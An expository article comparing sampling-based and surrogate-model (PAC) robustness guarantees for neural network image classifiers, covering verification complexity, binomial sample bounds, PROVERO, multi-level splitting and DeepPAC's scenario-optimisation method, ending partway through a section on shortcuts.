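# Guarantees about a Learned Model and Guarantees about a Sampling Distribution in the Evaluation of Machine-Learning Systems

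## What can test samples show about a system's robustness?

An image classifier is a neural network that uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each label on a fixed list, then outputs the label with the highest score. It may label an image correctly but mislabel a slightly altered copy. A classifier is robust if its correct labels stay the same under small changes to the image. Engineers who want to use a classifier in a car or an aircraft need a way to establish that it is robust. The simplest way is to alter an image at random thousands of times, run the network on every copy and count the errors.

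A neural network correctly labels an image of a seven from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a grey value from 0 to 255. If a tester lets every pixel change by at most 4 grey levels, each pixel can take up to nine values, so there are up to 9^784 altered images, a number with 749 digits. Ten thousand test runs leave practically all of them untried, but they can support a statistical statement about the whole set of altered images in two ways. The tester can count failures and bound how common they are, or fit a simpler function to the network's scores and reason about that function instead.

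### Strict robustness

Write x̂ for the original image and r for the largest change allowed to any pixel. The perturbation ball of radius r contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of x̂ by at most r. (It is really a cube in 784 dimensions. Mathematicians use "ball" for all points within a given distance, and the distance here, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel.)

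The score difference measures how close the network is to a mistake. If c is the correct label and f_i(x) is the network's score for label i on image x, then the score difference for a wrong label i is

Δ_i(x) = f_i(x) − f_c(x).

Suppose the correct label is "seven", and the network computes a score of 6.1 for "seven" and 4.8 for "one". The score difference for "one" is 4.8 − 6.1 = −1.3. The network classifies the input correctly if the score difference is negative for every wrong label, and incorrectly if any difference is positive.

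Strict robustness requires Δ_i(x) < 0 for every wrong label i and every image x in the ball. It is a local property, so a network can be robust around one image of a seven but not around another. A single misclassified image in the ball disproves robustness there, but correctly classified samples, however many, cannot prove it unless the tester also knows something about how the network behaves between them.

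### Why nobody simply proves it

For a small network, one can supply that further knowledge by analysing the network's weights. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU nodes, which compute max(0, v). A ReLU node passes a positive value on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If one fixes which of these two cases applies at every node, the network becomes a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly over a cube. But a network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 nodes.

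In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an algorithm that avoids most of this enumeration. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, by letting the values at a ReLU node temporarily violate the max(0, v) rule and repairing the violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to split a node into its two cases. They used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU nodes, about ten times as many as earlier tools could handle.

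They also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Strictly, the part in NP is finding a misclassified image, since anyone can check a proposed one by running the network. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several forms of it are co-NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

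These are worst-case results, and verification has been easier in practice than they suggest. The original runs on the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 edition of the field's annual competition allowed 116 seconds per property on the same networks. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 small colour photographs, with a radius of 2 out of 255. On one seven-layer network it certified 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. On a wider version of that network it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, although the wider network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 8 out of 255, the extra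 width made almost no difference to the timeouts. The competition includes one network with 138 million parameters, but the people who proposed its vision transformers had to cut them down to two or three layers.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that a complete verifier needs a search that is exponential in the worst case, whereas an incomplete one replaces the search with a faster approximation. The simplest approximation starts from the range of possible pixel values, computes the range of possible values layer by layer, and ends with a range for each score difference. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones. If they all lie wholly below zero, the network is strictly robust on the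 ball, but if any reaches above zero, the result is inconclusive.

### A safe radius and an unsafe radius

A perturbation ball contains every smaller ball around the same image, so a network that is strictly robust at radius 5 is also strictly robust at radius 4. Each image therefore has a threshold, the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Computing this threshold exactly is usually infeasible, but *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes how existing tools bound it from above and below.

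A sound verifier gives a lower bound on the threshold, because no misclassified image lies within a radius it certifies. An attack gives an upper bound when it finds a misclassified image, because the radius at which it found the image is certainly unsafe. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises a wrong label's score and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. If a verifier certifies radius 2 and an attack succeeds at radius 9, the threshold lies between 2 and 9, and any tool that reports 40 as strictly safe is wrong. A failed attack does not show that a radius is safe, because a better attack might succeed.

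The gap between the two can be hard to close. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers of the vision transformers in the 2026 competition used a radius of only 1/255. They removed the images on which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts had succeeded, and then those that a basic verifier could settle easily. For each network, they drew 100 images from those still undecided.

"Certainly safe" also needs a qualification. Verifiers prove statements about the network as a mathematical function with exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. The order of additions can vary with the hardware and even from run to run. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks whose behaviour changes with the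 order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed network would do. They designed these networks to behave this way, and an ordinary network will rarely differ so drastically from its exact version. But the verifier's lower bound holds for the exact function, and applying it to the deployed system requires a further argument about rounding. A tester who runs the deployed system on samples doesn't need that argument, at least as long as the system keeps running in the same environment.

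### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Sampling is used to estimate the share of images in the ball that fail, which Baluta and colleagues call the adversarial density, rather than to show that none fail. Ranking two networks by this share can give the opposite order from ranking them by the distance to their nearest misclassified point. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. The first has its nearest misclassified point farther away than the second, but it misclassifies most of the ball, while the second misclassifies only a small part.

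A share of images is defined only relative to a probability distribution over them. The test distribution is the one from which the test inputs are drawn. For a perturbation ball, it is often the uniform distribution, which makes every image in the ball equally likely. The tester needs independent draws from the test distribution and the ability to run the network, but no access to the weights. The resulting guarantee covers only that distribution. For example, if the samples contained only random pixel noise, the guarantee gives no bound on failures in fog.

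Every such guarantee involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The error rate, ε, is the largest share of the test distribution on which the guaranteed statement may fail. The significance level, η, is the largest probability that the guarantee is false because the sample was misleading, so the confidence is 1 − η.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, a guarantee of correct classification means that, with 99.9% confidence, the network misclassifies at most 1% of images drawn from the ball. The 99.9% describes the testing procedure. If the tester repeated the test many times, each time with a fresh sample, at most about one repetition in a thousand would end in a false guarantee. It does not mean that 99.9% of the images are safe, and making η smaller does not lower the permitted error rate of 1%. An attacker needs only one misclassified image, and 1% of a ball with 9^784 images is still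 a number with 747 digits.

(The letters vary between papers. Baluta and colleagues write ε for the radius, δ for the significance level and η for a tolerance around the share they are testing.)

### The claim about faithfulness

A sample-level guarantee bounds how often the network fails on inputs from the test distribution. A model-level guarantee combines a proof about a simpler function, fitted to the network's outputs, with a bound on how often the network differs from that function by more than a fixed margin. Both bounds hold at a stated confidence level.

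The contrast between guarantees about a learned model and guarantees about a sampling distribution comes from a 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, published in 2022 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). They described their guarantee as one "on the model level instead of sample distribution" and claimed that it leads to a more faithful and accurate evaluation of robustness. Their method fits a weighted sum of the pixel values to each score difference. In their experiments, it produced far smaller safe radii than the sampling tool of Baluta and colleagues, most of them between a verifier's bound and an attack's. *TrajPAC* (2023) applies the approach to networks that predict where pedestrians will walk.

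When Li and colleagues describe a guarantee "on the model level", they mean a guarantee about the fitted function. The phrase is easy to misread because "the model" usually means the trained network in writing on machine learning. Calling the network the "system under test" and the function that stands in for it the "surrogate" avoids this confusion.

The term "sample distribution", or "sampling distribution" in some papers, is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues use it for the test distribution, from which the inputs are drawn. To a statistician, a sampling distribution describes how an estimate varies from one sample to the next. If a network misclassifies exactly 1% of the ball and a tester draws 1,000 images, the expected number of errors is 10, but one sample may contain 7 and another 14. The distribution of those counts across samples is a sampling distribution in the statistician's sense.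 A guarantee involves both distributions, because the error rate ε is a share of the test distribution and the significance level η comes from the variation between samples.

Whether the claim is right depends on whether the evaluation should measure strict robustness, which requires that no point in the ball fails. By that standard, a tool looks plainly unfaithful if it reports a safe radius larger than one at which an attack has already succeeded. But a sample-level guarantee only limits the share of the ball that fails. Even if at most 1% of a ball fails, an attack can find a failure there within seconds. The model-level guarantee also has an error rate, and on that share of the ball the network may differ from the surrogate by any amount. So the smaller radii of Li and colleagues could mean that the surrogate carries real information about images nobody sampled, or only that the method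 sets a harder test.

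## How is a guarantee about the test distribution obtained?

The tester draws n images independently and at random from the ball, runs the network on each and records only whether the label is right. If the network misclassifies an unknown share p of the ball, each draw is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. The guarantee follows from the probabilities of such coin tosses.

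Computing p exactly is infeasible for a large network. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that even deciding whether p is below a given ε is PP-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether at least half of all truth assignments satisfy a logical formula, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it allows a small chance of a wrong answer.

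### When no sample fails

The probability that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If p is larger than ε, this probability is smaller than (1 − ε)^n. So the tester chooses n large enough that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ η, which means n ≥ ln(1/η) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001 the right-hand side is 687.3, so the tester needs 688 samples. If the network labels all 688 correctly, the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that the network misclassifies at most 1% of the ball.

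The formula for the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of weights or the shape of the failing region, which is the main advantage of sampling over the verifiers. A

 digit with 784 pixels and a colour photograph with 150,000 pixel values both need 688 samples, whatever the size of the network, although a larger network takes longer to run.

The number of flawless samples does depend heavily on ε:

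| Error rate ε | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999%, which makes η a thousand times smaller, only doubles the sample. Reducing the error rate ε tenfold takes about ten times as many runs, because for small ε the formula is close to ln(1/η)/ε. Baluta and colleagues measured about 0.003 seconds per image on large photograph classifiers. At that speed and 99.9% confidence, testing a single ball takes just under six hours for an error rate of one in a million and about 240 days for one in a billion. No statistical test that uses only passes and failures can avoid this growth in runs, because a network that fails on slightly more than a share ε of inputs will still produce n clean samples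 with probability close to (1 − ε)^n.

The formula also fails if the samples are not independent. Suppose a fault in the random-number generator makes the tester run every image twice. The 688 runs then include only 344 independent ones, and the confidence in the 1% claim drops from 99.9% to 96.8%. The system must also not carry anything over from one run to the next. Baluta and colleagues allow networks that use internal randomness, but not ones that use the outputs of earlier runs.

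### When some samples fail

A few failures do not rule out a guarantee, but they weaken it. If the tester sees k failures in n samples, the relevant probability is that of seeing k or fewer when the true rate is ε:

Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. If this sum is at most η, the tester can exclude failure rates above ε at confidence 1 − η. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^n. One failure in 688 samples supports an error rate of 1.34% at 99.9% confidence, not 1%. A tester who wants to allow one failure and still claim 1% has to plan for 920 samples.

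Many tools replace this sum with a normal approximation, which is risky when failures are rare. Huang and colleagues use this approximation, but their formulas give the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result as p(1 − p) instead of √(p(1 − p)). With ε = 0.01 and their default limit of 0.001 on the probability of a wrong acceptance, the printed formulas require 891 samples and allow up to seven failures. A network that fails on exactly 1% of the ball would pass this test about one time in three. Under the same limit, the exact sum allows no failures in 891 samples.

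*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) argues for the exact test on the ground that approximations can overstate the evidence, but its own illustration doesn't show this. In the illustration, a network fails on two of 30 samples, and the threshold is a failure rate of 1%. The exact test doesn't support the claim that the rate is at most 1%, and the Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation, puts the rate above 1.53%. Mu and Lim treat these results as conflicting, but both count against the network. If the true rate were 1%, two or more failures in 30 would occur with probability only 0.036, so the exact test also rejects a rate of at most 1% at the 5% level.

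### Stopping early

The binomial bound assumes that the tester fixed n before looking at any results. Suppose a tester plans 688 samples, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 920 because one failure is acceptable in a run of that length. Each plan is valid alone, but together they give a bad network two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false guarantee rises from 0.001 to about 0.0017, and more extensions would raise it further.

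Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a bound that permits this kind of monitoring. The standard Hoeffding inequality states that after n samples, with n fixed beforehand, the observed rate lies within √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) of the true one. They replace this margin with a wider one that holds however the tester decides when to stop:

√((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/η)/1.8) / n).

For 10,000 samples and η = 0.001, the margin grows from 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points. The tool certifies the network once the observed share of successes minus the margin reaches 1 − ε, and stops without certifying it once the share plus the margin falls below 1 − ε. Until then, it keeps sampling. It counts a sample as a success only if every label's probability has moved by less than half the original gap between the top two labels' probabilities, so some correctly classified images count as failures.

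The flexibility requires many more samples when the network is good. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.05 and, in several experiments, η = 10⁻¹⁰. At those settings, their rule needs about 6,900 samples to certify a network that never fails, compared with 449 under the zero-failure bound. The Hoeffding margin does not narrow for failure rates near zero, even though observed rates fluctuate very little there, so the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But the rule can stop early when a network is plainly bad. On photographs that they had rotated, blurred or changed in brightness and contrast, the average number of samples per image ranged from 2,420 to 9,950.

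### PROVERO

The tool of Baluta and colleagues, PROVERO, answers a yes-or-no question: is p at most a threshold θ? No finite sample can settle this reliably when p is extremely close to θ, so the tester also sets a tolerance, τ. The soundness condition has two halves:

- If p ≤ θ, PROVERO returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − η.
- If p > θ + τ, PROVERO returns "No" with probability at least 1 − η.

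Either answer is acceptable when the failure rate is between θ and θ + τ. A "Yes" therefore rules out only failure rates above θ + τ, so θ + τ corresponds to the error rate ε. In one of the MNIST settings, θ is 0.0001 and τ is 0.001, so the guaranteed error rate is eleven times the threshold θ.

The obvious method is to estimate p to within τ/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold θ. This takes 12 · ln(1/η)/τ² samples by the Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. With θ = 0.1, τ = 0.001 and η = 0.01, that is over 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues put the time at more than 1,083 GPU hours on a network that needs 70.9 milliseconds per image. If the true failure rate is 0.3, a much rougher estimate would be enough to show that it is above 0.1.

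PROVERO saves this effort by trying easy questions first. Its basic step, TESTER, takes two rates θ₁ < θ₂ and uses one batch of samples to decide between "p is at most θ₁" and "p is above θ₂". The batch size is

n = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/η).

Wide intervals need fewer samples because the gap is squared in the denominator. At η = 0.01, distinguishing a failure rate of 0.15 from 0.25 takes 875 samples, whereas distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore begins with a wide interval below θ and another above θ + τ. If TESTER finds that p is at most the lower end of the first, PROVERO returns "Yes". If TESTER finds that p is above the upper end of the second, PROVERO returns "No". Otherwise it halves the intervals towards the threshold and tries again, testing θ against θ + τ directly only as a last resort. The example that needed 55 million samples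 ends after 4,246 when the true failure rate is 0.3.

Each call to TESTER can err, so PROVERO divides the permitted error probability, η, among the calls. The halving procedure limits the number of calls in advance, to about 13 for θ = τ = 0.001. If each call errs with probability at most η/13, the probability that any of them errs is at most η. Batch size grows only logarithmically as the permitted error per call shrinks, so dividing η by 13 makes each batch about 56% larger at η = 0.01.

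PROVERO still uses far more samples than the zero-failure bound. In the MNIST setting with θ = 0.0001 and τ = 0.001 it took 80,424 on average, while 4,185 clean samples would exclude failure rates above 0.0011 at the same 99% confidence. The extra samples protect good networks from rejection. A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.0001 meets the threshold, yet it would produce at least one failure in 4,185 runs about a third of the time. PROVERO's soundness condition requires a "Yes" for that network with probability at least 99%. (In practice the tool gave no verdict in a few cases, under 5% on MNIST and under 2% on larger photographs.)

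### Searching for the largest radius

Testers usually want to know the largest radius at which a network passes. Baluta and colleagues find it by repeating the test at different radii. They attach 99% confidence to the radius they report, but that figure is the confidence of each single test. Huang and colleagues use a binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range and then discards half of it, and they allow the same error probabilities at every step. Neither paper describes a correction for repeated testing.

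A false "Yes" at any step can push the reported radius too high. A binary search over the 255 possible grey-level changes takes eight tests, and eight tests at 99% confidence guarantee only 92% confidence overall. The true confidence is probably much higher, since the network may fail so often at the larger radii that a false "Yes" there is very unlikely. Running each test at η/8 guarantees an overall confidence of 1 − η. For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this raises the zero-failure sample only from 688 to 895 per radius.

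Alternatively, the tester can try the radii in increasing order and stop at the first refusal. The tester can then report a radius whose failure rate exceeds ε only after wrongly passing the smallest such radius, and the probability of that is at most η. This method needs no correction for multiple tests, but reporting a radius of 40 grey levels takes 41 tests instead of eight.

Another weakness of binary search is that it assumes that if a ball fails the test, any larger ball containing it would also fail. Huang and colleagues assume that the number of misclassified images grows with the radius, and say that they have not proved the property the search needs. The number cannot fall as the ball grows, but the share of images in the ball that are misclassified can. In 784 dimensions, a 1% increase in the radius multiplies the volume of the ball by about 2,400. A network that failed on half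 of the smaller ball and nowhere else would fail on only 0.02% of the larger one. Real networks seldom behave like this near a correctly classified image, but a guarantee for the radius found by binary search covers only that ball, not the smaller balls inside it.

### Very rare failures

Passes and failures alone are a poor guide when failures are extremely rare, because almost every sample gives the same result. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, also use the scores, which show how close each sample came to failing. For each image they take the largest score difference over all wrong labels, which reaches zero at the point of failure. Their method, multi-level splitting, goes back to work on particle transmission by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

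1. Draw 10,000 images from the test distribution and compute the largest score difference for each.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the images reach, and discard the rest. If the level would be above zero, set it to zero.
3. Copy the surviving images at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a long series of small random steps, 1,000 in the main experiment. With uniform sampling, the procedure accepts a step only if the image stays in the ball and at or above the current level. (This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a restricted region.)
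5. Set a new, higher level from the new images, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of images that survive each level. If a tenth of the images survive each of the first six levels and 40% survive the seventh, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so a failure ten times rarer takes one more level rather than ten times the work. But each level takes about ten million runs of the network with these settings, so plain sampling is the better choice for common failures.

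Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Multi-level splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight with the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples per property. Neither method found violations of the other 328. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed closely.

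When multi-level splitting finds a failure, it produces an actual misclassified image, which disproves strict robustness. If it finds none, the levels could keep rising forever without reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a minimum such as e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and return zero. They are right that the final estimate would have been below the minimum, but the true failure rate could still be above it.

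The method could miss a small pocket of failures surrounded by images that the network classifies with large margins. The procedure discards the images near the pocket at the first level because their score differences are low. The remaining images then move towards higher scores elsewhere in the ball, and short random steps may never bring them back to the pocket. The known proof that the estimate is right on average assumes perfect sampling at every level, which a finite number of steps from copied images cannot achieve. The tester also cannot apply the binomial bound to the final images, because many are derived from the same earlier images and so are not independent. Plain sampling gives a weaker result that is easier to trust. It found no failures in 10 billion samples on each of the eight missed properties, which excludes, at 99.9% confidence, a failure rate above about 7 in 10 billion.

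### From one ball to a whole data set

A guarantee for one image provides little information about other images. Mu and Lim therefore propose a measure for a whole data set, called tower robustness. It is the probability that the network correctly labels a random image from the ball around a labelled image drawn at random from the data. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which the overall average equals the average of the averages within each ball.

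To bound it, they run an exact binomial test on the ball around each test image, with error rate κ and significance level α. If a share q of the images pass, their lower bound on tower robustness is

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α).

They discount q for wrong verdicts, credit each remaining image with a success rate of 1 − κ, and count all other images as complete failures. With their default κ = α = 0.1, the bound is only 73.6% even if every image passes. It is this low partly because of a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − α, which would raise the bound to 90%, so the published bound is valid but looser than necessary. They used it to compare six training methods on 10,000 test images each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best lower bound was above 90.6% at a radius of 8/255, and the second best was slightly above 80%.

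Mu and Lim's measure has practical advantages over a count of images that pass at some chosen κ. A tester can make that count look better by permitting a larger κ, but in Mu and Lim's bound a larger κ also lowers the factor 1 − κ. The measure can also combine verification with sampling, because an image that a verifier has certified as strictly robust counts as a pass.

But the bound lacks an overall confidence level because the formula treats the share q as exact, when it is estimated from a finite set of images. Applying the binomial bound to the number of images that pass could repair this. A simpler method is to draw one random perturbation for each of 10,000 independent test images and count the correct labels. If the network gets 9,100 right, the exact binomial bound puts tower robustness at about 90% or higher with 99.9% confidence. This method takes only 10,000 runs and doesn't require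 κ or α.

The exact test removes the errors of the normal approximation, but the number of samples it needs still grows as 1/ε. Averaging over the data also loses information about individual images. A tower robustness of 90% could mean that the network fails on a tenth of every ball, or that it fails on the entire ball around one image in ten and on none of the others.

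## How is a guarantee about a learned model obtained?

A pass-or-fail test discards the scores that the network computes for each label, although over many samples they show which pixels matter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, use the scores to fit a surrogate for the network inside one perturbation ball. Their tool, DeepPAC, works in three stages:

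1. Draw images at random from the ball, run the network on each and record the score differences.
2. Fit an affine function (a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant) to the score differences of each wrong label, and find a margin that covers the fitting errors.
3. Compute the largest value that each affine function takes anywhere in the ball and add the margin. If every result is negative, DeepPAC certifies the ball.

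Like PROVERO, DeepPAC does not use the network's weights. It does need the scores, so it cannot test a system that returns only a label.

### A PAC model and PAC-model robustness

Write Δ̃_i for the surrogate of the score difference Δ_i. The surrogates together form a PAC model of the score differences, with error rate ε, significance level η and margin λ, if

P( |Δ̃_i(x) − Δ_i(x)| ≤ λ for every wrong label i ) ≥ 1 − ε

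with confidence 1 − η. The probability is over images x from the test distribution, which for DeepPAC is the uniform distribution on the ball. The surrogates must also belong to a class of functions that the tester has chosen beforehand, here the affine functions. (The printed definition calls η the error rate and ε the significance level, but the formulas use them the other way round, as here.)

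The network is PAC-model robust on the ball if it has a PAC model for which

Δ̃_i(x) + λ < 0 for every wrong label i and every image x in the ball.

The first condition is statistical and may fail on a share ε of the ball. The second must hold on the whole ball, but it concerns only the surrogate, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Wherever the residual is within the margin, the network's own score difference is at most Δ̃_i(x) + λ. The second condition makes this bound negative, so the label is correct. PAC-model robustness therefore implies PAC robustness with the same ε and η.

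The definition puts no upper limit on the margin λ, so a surrogate that fits badly can still be a PAC model, but a large λ makes the second condition hard to meet. Li and colleagues chose affine functions because a neural network is differentiable almost everywhere and so is close to an affine function in a small enough ball. This argument weakens as the radius grows, because more ReLU nodes switch between their two cases inside the ball.

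### The linear programme

For an image with m pixels, the surrogate for label i has m + 1 coefficients, c_i,0 to c_i,m. DeepPAC's basic method chooses all the coefficients and the margin together by solving this problem:

minimise λ, with λ ≥ 0, subject to

−λ ≤ c_i,0 + c_i,1·x_1 + … + c_i,m·x_m − Δ_i(x) ≤ λ for every sampled image x and every wrong label i,

L ≤ c_i,k ≤ U for every coefficient, where L and U are fixed limits.

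This problem minimises the largest residual, rather than the sum of squared residuals as in ordinary regression, because the largest residual determines the margin. The unknowns are the coefficients and λ. The tester has already recorded the pixel values and score differences, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns, however irregular the network is. Standard linear programming software can solve such a problem if it fits in memory.

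Ideally the programme would contain a constraint for every image in the ball. It contains one only for each sampled image, so the tester needs to know how often the unsampled images would violate the fitted margin.

### Scenario optimisation

Control engineers had already met this problem. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives the example of a device that should cancel noise in a system whose four parameters are only roughly known. The engineer wants the two device settings that minimise the worst output variance over infinitely many possible parameter values. Scenario optimisation draws a finite number of these values at random and solves the problem for those alone. With 5,206 draws, it found settings that kept the variance at or below 1.16 in every case. The paper's theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that the variance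 under these settings exceeds 1.16 for at most 1% of the possible systems.

For a problem with d variables, the theorem requires

K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + d)

independent samples. It applies to any convex problem, meaning that if two choices of the variables satisfy a constraint, every choice on the straight line between them does too. Linear constraints always have this property. The network itself need not be convex or even continuous in its pixels, since only the dependence on the coefficients and the margin counts.

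The number of variables, d, matters because at most d constraints in such a problem would change the solution if removed. Suppose a tester draws K + 1 samples, sets the last one aside and solves the problem for the first K. The solution can violate the last constraint only if removing that constraint from the full problem changes the solution. The K + 1 samples are interchangeable, so the probability of this is at most d/(K + 1). On average, then, the solution violates at most a fraction d/(K + 1) of all constraints. The theorem turns this average into a statement with confidence 1 − η.

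The simple formula for K comes from a sharper condition, which Campi and colleagues also give:

Σ C(K, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(K − i) ≤ η, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

This is the binomial sum for a pass-or-fail test that allows d − 1 failures, so fitting d variables takes as many samples as that test. With d = 1, the condition reduces to the zero-failure rule, (1 − ε)^K ≤ η, which requires 688 samples for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. The simple formula gives 1,582, more than twice as many.

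The sampled problem has fewer constraints than the ideal one, so its optimum is never worse. In DeepPAC, the fitted margin is therefore never larger than the best margin for the whole ball, and is usually smaller.

### An example with two inputs

Li and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and two outputs. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, and the network assigns label 1 to the centre of this square, (0, 0). There is only one wrong label, so there is one score difference, Δ(x) = f₂(x) − f₁(x), and one surrogate:

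Δ̃(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂.

The three coefficients and the margin make four variables. For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the simple formula gives 200 × (6.908 + 4) = 2,181.6, so the tester needs 2,182 samples. (The sharper condition would need 1,302.) Solving the linear programme on these samples gives

c₀ = −22.4051, c₁ = 2.800, c₂ = −9.095 and λ = 9.821.

The surrogate rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so it is largest at the corner (1, −1), where its value is −22.4051 + 2.800 + 9.095 = −10.51. Adding the margin of 9.821 gives −0.69, so the surrogate plus the margin is negative on the whole square and the certificate holds. With 99.9% confidence, the network's score difference is within 9.821 of the surrogate on at least 99% of the square, and is therefore negative there.

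It is worth comparing this certificate with the network itself. Li and colleagues print the weights in a diagram and don't write out the resulting function, but one way of matching the weights to the connections agrees closely with their fit. On this reading, the second hidden node outputs zero throughout the square, and

Δ(x) = 6 · max(0, 3x₁ − 10x₂ − 9) − 24.

The score difference is flat at −24 on 93% of the square, then rises steeply to exactly 0 at the corner (1, −1). No affine function can fit this shape closely, which is why the margin is so large. The two labels tie at the corner, and a tie is enough to violate strict robustness. The surrogate's residual there is 10.51, which is larger than the margin. The certificate is still correct because the residual exceeds the margin on only about 0.14% of the square, and the allowed error rate is 1%.

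However, the certificate depends on the sampling. With a constraint for every point in the square, the best possible margin would be about 10.15. The surrogate plus the margin would then be exactly 0 at the corner, and DeepPAC would not issue the certificate. The 2,182 samples gave a smaller margin because none lay close enough to the extreme corners.

### The cost on real images

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and nine wrong labels. The nine surrogates have 9 × 785 = 7,065 coefficients, and the margin brings the number of variables to 7,066. At ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the simple formula requires about 1.41 million samples. Each sample contributes two inequalities for each of the nine labels, so the programme has more than 25 million inequalities. The sharper condition roughly halves the number of samples, to about 730,000, which is still far too many.

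Li and colleagues could not solve the programme even at ε = 0.4, where the surrogate may miss by more than the margin on 40% of the ball. At this setting the programme requires about 35,000 samples and more than 630,000 inequalities, and the solver ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

Unlike the zero-failure test, the full programme needs a sample whose size grows with the number of pixel values times the number of labels. A colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values and 1,000 possible labels would require about 30 billion samples. DeepPAC therefore uses three shortcuts to fit the surrogate on such images instead of solving the full programme, and then measures the margin again on new samples.

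### Three shortcuts

Component-based learning fits each wrong label's surrogate separately. For MNIST, this replaces one programme with 7,066 variables with nine programmes of 786 variables each. In an earlier version of the paper, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC Learning* (2021), Li and colleagues solved a programme of this smaller kind in 89.4 seconds at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.02, the solver stopped with an error after more than two hours.

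Fitting the surrogates separately also weakens the guarantee. Each of the nine may exceed its margin on a different 1% of the ball, so together they may fail on 9% of it. Each surrogate has its own sample, and any of the nine samples could be misleading, which lowers the confidence from 99.9% to 99.1%.

With 1,000 labels, even separate fitting requires 999 programmes. DeepPAC can instead fit one surrogate to the untargeted score difference, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the correct label's score. This requires only one programme, but the function bends wherever a different wrong label becomes the highest-scoring one, so an affine surrogate fits it less well.

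Focused learning reduces the number of variables within each programme. DeepPAC first fits all the coefficients on a modest batch of samples, using ordinary least squares if the images are large. It then selects the κ coefficients with the largest absolute values, fixes the rest, and fits those κ again, together with the margin, on a second batch of K₂ samples. The sample bound limits how many coefficients it can refit:

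κ ≤ K₂·ε/2 − ln(1/η) − 1.

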